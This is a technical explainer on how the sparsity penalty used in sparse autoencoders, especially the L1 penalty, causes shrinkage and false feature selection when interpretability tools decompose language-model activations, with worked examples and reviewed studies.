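# How the choice of sparsity penalty biases which internal features interpretability tools recover

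## What is a sparsity penalty, and why do interpretability tools need one?

A sparsity penalty is a term in a training objective that discourages a model from using many of its components at once. Statisticians have long used such terms to pick a few relevant variables out of many. They are also central to one branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, where they help break a network's internal activity into pieces that a person can examine one by one. The form of the penalty affects which pieces the method finds.

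### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to those numbers, and the last layer turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An activation vector, written x here, is a snapshot of the residual stream at one layer or of some other set of internal values.

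The individual numbers in x are a poor guide to what the network is representing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature (a property the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script") has its own direction in the space of activations, and that x is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. If the directions d₁, d₂, … have length one and form the columns of a matrix D, and the vector h lists the weights in this sum, then x ≈ Dh.

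The linear picture is an approximation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points to quantities that vary along curved surfaces and to concepts that span several dimensions. But sparse autoencoders, the tools discussed below, start from the linear picture, and it is a reasonable setting in which to assess how well they work.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but networks may represent more than m features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

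Shi and colleagues work out when features should share space, using the smallest possible case. Two independent features, each on with probability p, share a single number, x = h₁ − h₂. A positive x is read as the first feature and a negative x as the second, which fails only when both are on and cancel out. That happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected number of errors is 2p². Reserving the number for the first feature and always treating the second as off gives p expected errors. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors whenever p is below one half, and very few when the features are rarely active. For p = 0.01, the expected number of errors is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

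Training can produce such arrangements on its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When the features were sparser, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. The experiment shows that superposition can occur in a natural setup. Many researchers think it also occurs on a large scale in language models, but that is an inference.

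Superposition forces directions to overlap, but the overlap can be quite small. If n directions share m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more in absolute value. This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions.

### Why a wide dictionary leaves the answer open

Suppose that someone already knew every direction in D. Working out which features are active in a given x would still be difficult, because x = Dh has more unknowns than equations. Take three directions in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), and d₃ halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. The activation vector x = (1, 1) then has infinitely many exact decompositions, among them these:

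| Strengths (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Nonzero strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 3 | 1.71 |

All of these decompositions reconstruct x perfectly, so we need a criterion other than reconstruction error to determine which is right. The usual one is sparsity, which means choosing the decomposition with the fewest active features, in this case d₃ alone.

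The ambiguity is more extreme if the three directions are at 120° to each other, because they then sum to zero. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, so the strengths (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all describe the same vector. If the network only activates one of these features at a time, the sparsest answer is always correct. But if it activates all three equally, x is zero, just as when none is active, and no method could distinguish the two cases.

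Sparsity is therefore an assumption about the network, and recovering the features depends on it. By a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, if at most k out of n features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k) is enough to recover them exactly, given a suitable D. But if the assumption is false, the sparsest answer can be wrong and still fit perfectly. In the table's example, if features 1 and 2 were both active, choosing d₃ would be a mistake, yet it would reconstruct that input just as well.

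### The sparse autoencoder and its objective

In practice nobody knows D either. Sparse dictionary learning estimates the directions and the strengths together, from a large collection of activation vectors. The most common tool for doing so in interpretability is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes

h = ReLU(W(x − b) + c),

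where W, b and c are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input as Dh + b. (The offset b matters in training but not for the arguments here, which leave it out.)

Each hidden unit is called a latent, and its direction is one column of D. Together, these directions form the dictionary. The vector h is the code of the input. Its support is the set of latents that are nonzero in it, and L0 is the size of the support, which papers usually average over inputs. Researchers hope that the latents, which are part of the tool, match one to one with the features, which are part of the network under study, and much of the literature is about how often they do.

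Dictionaries are often far wider than the activations they describe. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, which is less than 0.001% of the largest dictionary.

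Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise, on average over the data,

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ·P(h).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. P is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. Many SAE papers leave out the factor of one half, so their coefficients are twice the equivalent λ here. For example, the coefficient of 5 that Templeton and colleagues used corresponds to λ = 2.5.

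The columns of D need a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing Dh, by halving every strength and doubling every column. Templeton and colleagues prevent this differently, by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

### From counting latents to the L1 penalty

The obvious choice for P is L0 itself, the number of active latents, but it is very hard to minimise. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 latents out of 4,096, too many to try one by one. Gradient-based training can't minimise L0 directly either, because a small change in a strength almost never changes how many strengths are nonzero.

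No known algorithm finds the sparsest code quickly in every case. The problem is NP-hard, which means that such an algorithm would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known fast method. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, extend the hardness proof to non-negative codes, the kind SAEs produce. Small problems can still be solved exactly. Jokar and Pfetsch, in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, used exact solutions to evaluate five heuristics, the approximate methods that larger problems require.

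The standard substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths: P(h) = |h₁| + |h₂| + …. It falls steadily as any strength falls, so training always has a slope to follow. With D fixed, the whole objective is also convex in h, so a search that can make no further local improvement has reached the best value there is. (Training an SAE changes D as well, and that guarantee is then lost.)

L1 often gives the same answer as counting, as in the table above, where both pick d₃. More generally, if a single feature produced x, the strengths in any exact code add up to at least the length of x, and only codes that use x's own direction reach that minimum. With several active features, whether L1 and counting agree depends on how the features' directions overlap.

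Still, L1 measures a different thing from L0. One latent at strength 4 costs as much as four latents at strength 1, whereas counting would charge one unit for the former and four for the latter. An L1 penalty therefore also rewards making active latents weaker than they should be, an error known as shrinkage. Most newer designs try to get closer to counting:

- ReLU with L1 is the original recipe, with the encoder above and a penalty on the sum of strengths.
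- Gated SAEs separate whether a latent fires from how strongly, and penalise only the part that controls firing.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and penalise the count itself, using an approximate gradient.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on every input and need no penalty term.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same cut-off across a batch of inputs, so that k becomes an average and individual inputs can use more or fewer latents.

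The autoencoder's encoder is simple, and better solvers for sparse codes exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several solvers and chose the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger solver could extract features that the network itself cannot access.

### Weak, rare and correlated features

Discussions of what SAEs miss often run together three properties of a feature that have different effects on training.

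A weak feature has low strength when it is active. A rare feature has a low firing frequency, meaning it is active on a small share of inputs, whatever its strength. A correlated feature either tends to fire together with another feature or has a direction close to another's. These two kinds of correlation are distinct, since features can fire together constantly and still have perpendicular directions.

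The properties can vary independently, as artificial data show. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activation vectors from features with known directions. For each vector, it draws one random number per feature, with a chosen degree of correlation between the numbers. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give it the intended frequency, and a separate draw sets its strength. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their base firing frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, a factor of 800, but their average strengths range only from 5 down to 4, so the rarest features are nearly as strong as the most common. Most features also belong to a hierarchy in which, say, "golden retriever" can fire only when "dog" does, an especially tight form of correlation.

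Weakness and rarity affect the objective differently. Suppose no latent represents a certain feature, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else. On each input where the feature is active with strength s, the reconstruction misses it and the error rises by ½s². If the feature fires with frequency p, the average error rises by ½ps². A feature of strength 4 that fires on 0.05% of inputs adds 0.004 to the average error, and so does a feature of strength 0.14 that fires on 40% of them.

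On a single input, though, the penalty affects weak and rare features differently. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.5, activating a latent for the weak feature always adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. For the rare feature, activating a latent with the right direction reduces the error by much more than it adds to the penalty whenever the feature occurs. How often a feature occurs doesn't affect this calculation, but it matters in training, because the dictionary and encoder are learned from an average over inputs, and few of those inputs contain the rare feature. A smaller λ is therefore an obvious remedy to try for a weak feature, but it is much less clear that it would help with a rare one.

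Correlation is a separate problem because it involves pairs of features, so the frequency and strength of each feature don't reveal it. If the features along d₁ and d₂ in the plane always fire together at equal strength, a single latent along d₃ reconstructs every input perfectly with an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2, and nothing in the activations shows that there were two features.

The Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their small model is an example of a real feature that is rare but strong. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the corresponding latent is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the latent is barely active, so the strong activations are the reliable indicators of Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to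 a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons would probably never have noticed the feature.

### Why so much of the evidence is synthetic

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so nobody can directly check how many of them a dictionary contains. Researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilds its inputs, but these can be badly misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four SAE designs on activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When firing frequencies varied widely between features, as they seem to in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three recovered between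 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Every feature's strength came from the same distribution, so the features the SAEs missed were rare but not weak.

This is a severe test because the data had only about 100 dimensions, which is roughly how many are needed to recover 20 active features out of 3,200 under the compressed sensing formula, ignoring constants. Recovery was still possible, at least when every feature fired equally often. In that case, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

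Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe synthetic data as a lower-bound test. SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are directions. An SAE that fails on synthetic data, where that assumption holds, is unlikely to work on a language model, where it may not. Success is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how correlated they are, so synthetic data generated with the wrong settings could be too easy.

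Networks that play board games partly avoid this problem, because researchers can infer from the rules what some of the features ought to be. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a network trained to predict chess moves. The score measured how well single latents picked out properties of the board, such as which piece stands where. The best dictionaries reached 0.48, against 0.98 for linear classifiers trained on the correct answers. But the list of properties includes only those somebody thought of, and the network may represent others.

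## How far does an L1 penalty shrink the features it finds?

When feature directions are perpendicular, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the shrinkage.

### Soft thresholding

Suppose that the dictionary is correct, and that a feature with true strength m has a direction perpendicular to every other direction in it. The strength that the code assigns to this feature, written a here, then has no effect on the rest of the reconstruction. Its part of the objective is

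½(m − a)² + λa.

Start from a = 0 and raise it in small steps. A step of size ε lowers the reconstruction error by about (m − a)ε and adds λε to the penalty, so it pays off as long as the gap m − a is larger than λ. The best value is therefore a = m − λ, where the gap is exactly λ. If m is no larger than λ, even the first step costs more than it saves, and the best value is zero. Statisticians call this rule, a = max(m − λ, 0), soft thresholding. With λ = 1 it gives:

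| True strength | Strength in the code | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

An L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature that survives, so weak features lose a much larger share of their strength. This exaggerates the ratio between strong and weak features. The first feature in the table is about 8 times as strong as the third, but in the code it is 45 times as strong. The distortion also affects alarms set at a fixed strength and comparisons of strengths between two models.

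When a paper leaves out the factor of one half on the squared error, the L1 penalty reduces a feature's strength by λ/2 instead of λ. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out, so in its example λ = 1 reduces a strength of 1 to 0.5, whereas the rule above would give zero.

The rule doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, but it can make a weak feature look rarer than it is. If the feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and λ = 1, the half of its occurrences below 1 disappear from the code, so the latent fires half as often as the feature occurs. The average strength of the remaining occurrences falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

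An L1 penalty also shrinks the weights in regression. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposed the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", as a way to predict one quantity from a weighted sum of others. The SAE objective poses the same problem for each input, with x as the quantity to predict, the dictionary's directions as the predictors, and the code as the weights.

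For perpendicular predictors, Tibshirani compared the lasso's constant subtraction with two older methods. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, multiplies all of them by the same factor and never sets one to zero. Best-subset selection, which corresponds to penalising the number of active latents, leaves the largest weights unchanged and drops the rest. Tibshirani thought some shrinkage was useful because slightly biased weights can predict better when the data are noisy, but the benefit is less clear when the goal is to read the strengths themselves.

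A ReLU encoder can carry out soft thresholding exactly because, as *AbsTopK* (2025) points out, the rule is the same as subtracting λ and then applying a ReLU. When the directions are perpendicular, the encoder only has to measure how far x extends along each one (W = Dᵀ) and subtract λ (c = −λ for every latent). This subtraction keeps weak activity out of the code, but it also lowers every strong activation by λ.

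### Overlap makes the loss uneven

Under superposition, some directions must overlap, so how much a feature shrinks depends on which other features are active. The argument about small steps still applies. In the best code, a small increase in any active latent must reduce the error by exactly as much as it raises the penalty, so each active direction has an inner product of λ with the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

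Suppose that the code has the right support, and let G be the matrix of cosine similarities between the active directions. The losses, m − h for each active feature, are then

λG⁻¹(1, 1, …, 1).

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) derives a general lasso solution, which implies that when two active features have directions with cosine similarity c, the penalty shrinks each feature's coefficient by λ/(1 + c). A similarity of 0.5 reduces the shrinkage to two thirds of λ, because the shortfall in one feature leaves a residual that points partly along the other. A similarity of −0.5 doubles the shrinkage to 2λ. Both coefficients always shrink by the same amount, as Robert Tibshirani had already noted for pairs of predictors with positive weights.

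With three features the losses can differ. In one example, λ = 1 and three active features each have strength 3. The middle direction has a similarity of 0.6 with each of the outer two, which are perpendicular to each other. The losses are 1.43, −0.71 and 1.43, so the code contains strengths of 1.57, 3.71 and 1.57. The penalty makes the middle feature look stronger than it is, because strength along the middle direction partly reconstructs both neighbours but counts only once in the penalty.

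Overlap can also eliminate a feature that would survive on its own. If the outer features have strength 1.3 instead of 3, the best code gives the three features strengths of 0, 3.56 and 0. Each outer feature would have kept a strength of 0.3 if it had appeared alone.

Similarities much smaller than 0.6 still add up when many latents are active. If 100 active latents point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical similarity between two of them is about 0.036, but one latent's similarities with the other 99 typically sum to about 0.36, positive or negative. As a rough estimate, the amount of shrinkage then varies by a third of λ from latent to latent. It also varies for the same latent across inputs.

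### Measuring shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey called this shrinkage feature suppression. In early 2024 they trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia 70M, a small open language model whose activations have 512 dimensions. Their L1 coefficient corresponds to λ ≈ 0.51 in this report's notation. The reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activation vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5% as long in the last.

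Short reconstructions alone don't establish shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that any imperfect reconstruction without an overall bias in scale must be shorter than its input on average. For example, an SAE that misses a quarter of the squared length of its inputs would produce reconstructions about 87% as long without any shrinkage, which is in the middle of Wright and Sharkey's range.

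A better way to measure shrinkage is to check whether rescaling the reconstructions would reduce their error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define γ as the number to divide all reconstructions by to minimize their average squared error. If γ is 1, there is no overall bias, and if it is below 1, the reconstructions are too small. On a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as λ increased. It was close to 1 for Gated SAEs, which exempt feature strengths from the penalty.

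The amount of shrinkage therefore depends on how sparse a code the researcher wants. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for instance, include L1 autoencoders among their baselines and adjust the coefficient λ automatically until L0 reaches a target. A lower target generally needs a larger λ, which shrinks the feature strengths more.

Since γ is a single number for the whole dictionary, it can't show which latents shrink most. To find out, Wright and Sharkey froze one SAE's encoder and retrained its decoder without the penalty, along with a scaling factor for each latent. Weaker latents tended to need larger factors, as soft thresholding predicts, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the latent's strength.

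But the factor also had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of firing frequency, which the rule for perpendicular features does not predict. More frequent latents tended to need larger corrections. This counts against the idea that rare features shrink most, although Wright and Sharkey left out a large group of nearly dead latents, so we can infer little about the rarest ones.

The most direct test is to refit the strengths without the penalty and see whether they rise. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) first ran the encoder on each input and recorded which latents were active. Keeping those latents and the dictionary fixed, they then searched for the non-negative strengths that gave the smallest reconstruction error. If the encoder is only imprecise, some strengths should rise and others fall, but if a penalty has pushed them down,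 they should rise on average.

The strengths rose on average in the autoencoders with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty. The new strengths improved the reconstructions of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them, so shrinkage can't be the only reason the L1 autoencoders did worse.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy network that squeezes 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs, and the network learned to represent 22 of them and drop the other 10. Bal trained an L1 autoencoder and a TopK autoencoder on its activations, each with 128 latents, of which about four were active at a time, and refitted the strengths on 5,000 new activation vectors:

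| Autoencoder | Average change in strength | Reduction in its own reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The first column is good evidence of shrinkage. The second is easy to misread, because refitting also removed most of the error in the TopK autoencoder, which had no shrinkage to correct. A large part of the 91% is probably due to ordinary imprecision in the encoder.

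These percentages are unlikely to apply to language models. The refit adjusts four strengths in only 8 dimensions, so it can match up to half of the dimensions exactly. In Wright and Sharkey's autoencoders, the average number of active latents was at most 81 in 512 dimensions. The toy inputs also contain only about one of the 22 represented features on average, so both autoencoders used several times as many latents per input as there were features to find. Although Bal knew the true features, the test compares the encoder's strengths with refitted ones. The 22.5% is therefore the bias relative to the best strengths for the learned dictionary, which may differ from the true strengths.

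### What refitting can restore

One response to these results is to stop penalising strengths altogether, but this can create another problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how TopK autoencoders can represent the direction in which activations vary most by combining several latents that point only partly along it, with the unwanted parts cancelling out. TopK does not favour a single well-aligned latent over such a combination if the combination fits within its limit of k active latents. An L1 penalty does, because partly aligned latents need a larger total strength. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK made the latents more similar across separate training runs.

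Refitting keeps the L1 penalty for choosing latents but removes its effect on their strengths. As in the test, the procedure is to choose the latents with the penalty, then find their best strengths without it. For ordinary regression, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) prove in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* that refitting after the lasso has a smaller bias than the lasso alone, and that its error falls at least as fast as the lasso's as the amount of data grows. This holds even if the lasso misses some of the relevant variables.

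Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, refit feature strengths during training. Their method replaces the encoder with a search for the best L1 code for each input, refits the strengths in that code, and uses the refitted code to update the dictionary. Without the refitting, the dictionary would learn from strengths that are systematically too low. The method recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly in 16 settings, but refitting is only one of several differences from a standard SAE, so it may explain only a small part of this result.

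Wright and Sharkey tried a correction that takes less computation, a single scaling factor for each latent. Averaged over the six layers, it reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and undid 16% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by replacing the real activations with reconstructions. Retraining the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. When they also let the encoder train without the penalty, the codes quickly stopped being sparse.

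Soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from a latent's strength, so a single scaling factor cannot fully correct the error. If a latent's true strengths on two inputs are 3 and 1.2 and the code contains 2 and 0.2, a factor of 1.5 fixes the first but only raises the second to 0.3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore learned both a factor and a shift for each latent of an L1 autoencoder, while keeping its encoder and decoder directions fixed. This removed the overall bias but closed only a small part of the performance gap with a Gated autoencoder. They concluded that most of the advantage of Gated SAEs comes from learning better directions, which adjusting the strengths afterwards cannot provide.

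Refitting can also change the results of experiments that use the code to alter a network's behaviour. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences that differ in whether "is" or "are" should come next. They transferred the strengths of a few grammar-related latents from one sentence to the other and checked whether the model's preference between the two words changed to match. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the transfer succeeded 175 times with the encoder's own strengths. With refitted strengths, scaled so that the overall change to the activations was equally large, 11 of those 175 transfers failed and one that had failed before succeeded.

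The dictionaries in that study come from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which don't rely on a plain L1 penalty, so the differences don't measure shrinkage. It is also unclear which strengths are closer to what the network uses, and a lower reconstruction error doesn't show which ones are.

Refitting cannot bring back a feature that the penalty has set to zero, because it only adjusts latents that are already nonzero. In the first table, it would restore the strengths of 10, 3 and 1.2, but the feature with strength 0.8 would stay at zero. Refitting can also make the remaining strengths less accurate. In the example with true strengths of 1.3, 3 and 1.3, the L1 code contains only the middle feature, with a strength of 3.56. Refitting raises this to 4.56, further from the true value of 3, because the middle latent now accounts for as much of its missing neighbours' contribution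 as it can.

Belloni and Chernozhukov explain that refitting works well despite such omissions because the variables the lasso leaves out have relatively small weights, so losing them does little harm to predictions. In their simulations, with 5 relevant variables among 500, refitting helped considerably when the relevant weights were of intermediate size and made little difference when they were very small. The omissions matter more when the goal is to find out which features are present than when it is to predict or reconstruct something, since a feature that contributes little to the activation vector may still be the one a researcher is looking for.

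Recovering weak features requires a smaller λ when choosing the support. With λ = 0.5, the feature of strength 0.8 would survive at 0.3, and refitting could then restore it to 0.8. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 penalty and cutting off the weaker latents afterwards sometimes works better than using a penalty high enough to reach the same sparsity directly. But the cut-off can remove the weak features again, and without it, a small λ activates more latents that correspond to no active feature.

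## When does an L1 penalty select the wrong features?

An L1 penalty leaves part of the input x out of every reconstruction. If the missing part overlaps enough with latents whose features are absent from x, the code that minimises the objective activates those latents as well.

### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose again that the dictionary is correct and that x is an exact sum of features with positive strengths. Let r = x − Dh be the part of x that the reconstruction misses. A non-negative code minimises the objective exactly when

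- dⱼ·r = λ for every active latent j, and
- dⱼ·r ≤ λ for every inactive latent j.

The first line is the balance between error and penalty described earlier. The second follows from the same argument about small steps, since turning on an inactive latent lowers the objective only if dⱼ·r is greater than λ. Because the objective is convex, a code that meets both conditions minimizes it.

Now take a code with exactly the right support, S. Its strengths fall short of the true ones by λG⁻¹(1, …, 1), where G is the matrix of cosine similarities between the active directions. If D_S is the matrix of active directions, the missing part is therefore r = λD_S G⁻¹(1, …, 1). Putting this into the requirement for inactive latents and dividing by λ gives

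dⱼᵀD_S G⁻¹(1, …, 1) ≤ 1 for every inactive latent j.

This is the irrepresentable condition. The left-hand side is the sum of the weights in the linear combination of active directions that comes closest to dⱼ. If this sum is more than 1, the active directions represent dⱼ too well, and latent j becomes active even though its feature is absent.

λ has cancelled out, and the strengths of the features don't appear either. If a set of active features violates the condition, a smaller penalty won't fix it, and neither will stronger features. The condition depends only on how the directions overlap and on which features are active together.

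Recovering the right support also requires every active latent to keep a positive strength after shrinkage, so each true strength must exceed λ times the matching entry of G⁻¹(1, …, 1). This minimum is λ for perpendicular features, as in soft thresholding, but overlap between features can raise or lower it. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) explains that the irrepresentable condition rules out false selections, while the minimum-size condition rules out omissions. A smaller λ does help avoid omissions, because it lowers the minimum strength required.

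The irrepresentable condition dates from 2006. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, credit Meinshausen and Bühlmann with an early version called neighbourhood stability. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used the lasso to work out which variables in a large network depend directly on each other, and proved that it identifies them correctly even when the variables far outnumber the observations. Zhao and Yu restated the condition for ordinary regression in the same year. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gave exact requirements for a single data set, including the effect of noise, and noted that variants were already known.

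Statisticians call the condition "nearly" necessary and sufficient because of noise. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, distinguish a weak form, in which the total only has to be below 1, from a strong form, in which it has to stay below some fixed number less than 1. The weak form is necessary for the lasso to select the right variables reliably, and the strong form is sufficient if the coefficients are large enough and some technical assumptions hold. The gap between the two forms is a margin for noise. If the total for an inactive latent is 0.8, the latent stays off as long as noise adds less than 0.2λ to dⱼ·r. A larger λ therefore tolerates more noise, but it also raises the minimum strength a feature needs to be selected.

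### An example with three directions

Let d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529). The first two are perpendicular, and d₃ has a similarity of 0.6 with each. Suppose that only features 1 and 2 are active, each with strength 1, so x = (1, 1, 0). Because d₃ points partly out of the plane of d₁ and d₂, which contains x, only the true combination reproduces x exactly, unlike in the example with three directions in a plane.

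The L1 penalty still selects the wrong features. The closest approximation to d₃ using d₁ and d₂ is 0.6d₁ + 0.6d₂, whose weights sum to 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the best code gives d₁ and d₂ strengths of 0.857 each and d₃ a strength of 0.071. Without d₃ in the dictionary, d₁ and d₂ would each have a strength of 0.9.

Starting from strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, we can raise h₃, the false latent, by ε and lower h₁ and h₂ by 0.6ε each without changing the reconstruction within the plane. The total strength falls by 0.2ε, which reduces the penalty by 0.2λε. But the reconstruction also moves out of the plane by 0.529ε, which adds ½ × 0.28ε² to the error. For small ε, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, because ε² shrinks faster than ε. The total loss is lowest at ε = 0.2λ/0.28, or about 0.71λ.

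The strength of the false latent is thus proportional to λ, up to the point where the true latents vanish:

| λ | Strength of each true latent | Strength of the false latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

At small values of λ, the false latent is weakly active alongside the others, and a threshold could remove it. When λ is between 0.7 and 1.2, it is the only active latent. Suppose the three latents stand for French text, legal text and Quebec court rulings. Under a strong penalty, the code for a contract from Paris would contain only the latent for Quebec court rulings.

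This mistake is hard to detect from the reconstruction error. At λ = 0.1, the squared error is 1.07% of the squared length of x, compared with 1% if d₃ were absent. Van de Geer and Müller (2012) point out in *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* that selecting the right variables is generally harder than predicting well and needs stronger conditions. Refitting the strengths without the penalty would help at λ = 0.1, since it would return exactly 1, 1 and 0. But at λ = 1 only the false latent is left to refit, and it gets a strength of 1.2 and accounts for 72% of the squared length of x.

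With the same dictionary, only one of the seven possible combinations of active features, features 1 and 2 together, violates the condition. If only feature 1 is active, the total for d₃ is 0.6, and the L1 code correctly leaves d₃ out. If features 1 and 3 are active, the total for d₂ is 0.375, which also satisfies the condition.

When more features are active together, smaller overlaps with an irrelevant feature can violate the irrepresentable condition. Gauraha and Parui consider four perpendicular active variables and one irrelevant variable that has the same correlation ρ with each. Geometrically, ρ can be as large as 0.5, but the condition holds only up to 0.25. For k perpendicular active features the limit is 1/k, so with 32 of them an irrelevant direction can violate the condition with a similarity of just over 0.031 to each.

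### Why non-negative codes help

In ordinary regression, weights can be negative, so the condition limits the absolute value of the total. If the third direction were −d₃ instead of d₃, its total would be −1.2, and an ordinary lasso would make the same mistake by selecting it with a weight of −0.071. An SAE with a ReLU encoder can't do this because its latents are never negative. The condition then sets only an upper limit on the total, so directions that point away from the active ones are harmless.

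Non-negative codes also remove the need to consider different signs. Gauraha and Parui note that a statistician doesn't know the signs of the true weights in advance, and so has to ask for a condition that holds for every combination of them. In an SAE every active latent is positive. (This advantage disappears if the dictionary contains both a direction and its opposite, since one latent can then do the work of the other's negative values.)

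*Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling* (2015) covers inputs that are not exact sums of dictionary directions, which probably includes activation vectors. It derives two requirements that together guarantee that the non-negative lasso selects the right directions. One limits how far the input may depart from such a sum, and the other sets a minimum strength for the directions in the sum. The lasso often selects the right directions even when an input doesn't meet these requirements.

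### False selections early on the lasso path

An L1 penalty can select false features even without unusually large overlaps, weak features or noise. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) studies independent random variables with strong effects. It examines the lasso path, the series of solutions as λ falls from a high value towards zero. The path starts with every weight at zero, and variables then enter one at a time (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008, *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*). Ideally, all the true variables would enter before any false one.

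Su and colleagues simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 variables, of which 200 had a true weight of 4, with noise of standard deviation 1. This is an easy problem because ordinary least squares almost always gives the 200 true variables the largest weights. Yet on average the lasso had selected only 32 of them when it selected its first false variable. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false.

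Su and colleagues also prove that, if a fixed share of the variables is relevant, no choice of λ keeps both false selections and omissions low as the problem grows. This remains true without noise and with arbitrarily strong effects. They attribute the problem to shrinkage. Each selected variable leaves some of its effect unexplained, and the leftovers from many variables add up to what they call shrinkage noise, which can happen to line up with an irrelevant variable. (Penalising the number of variables avoids this in the same setting.)

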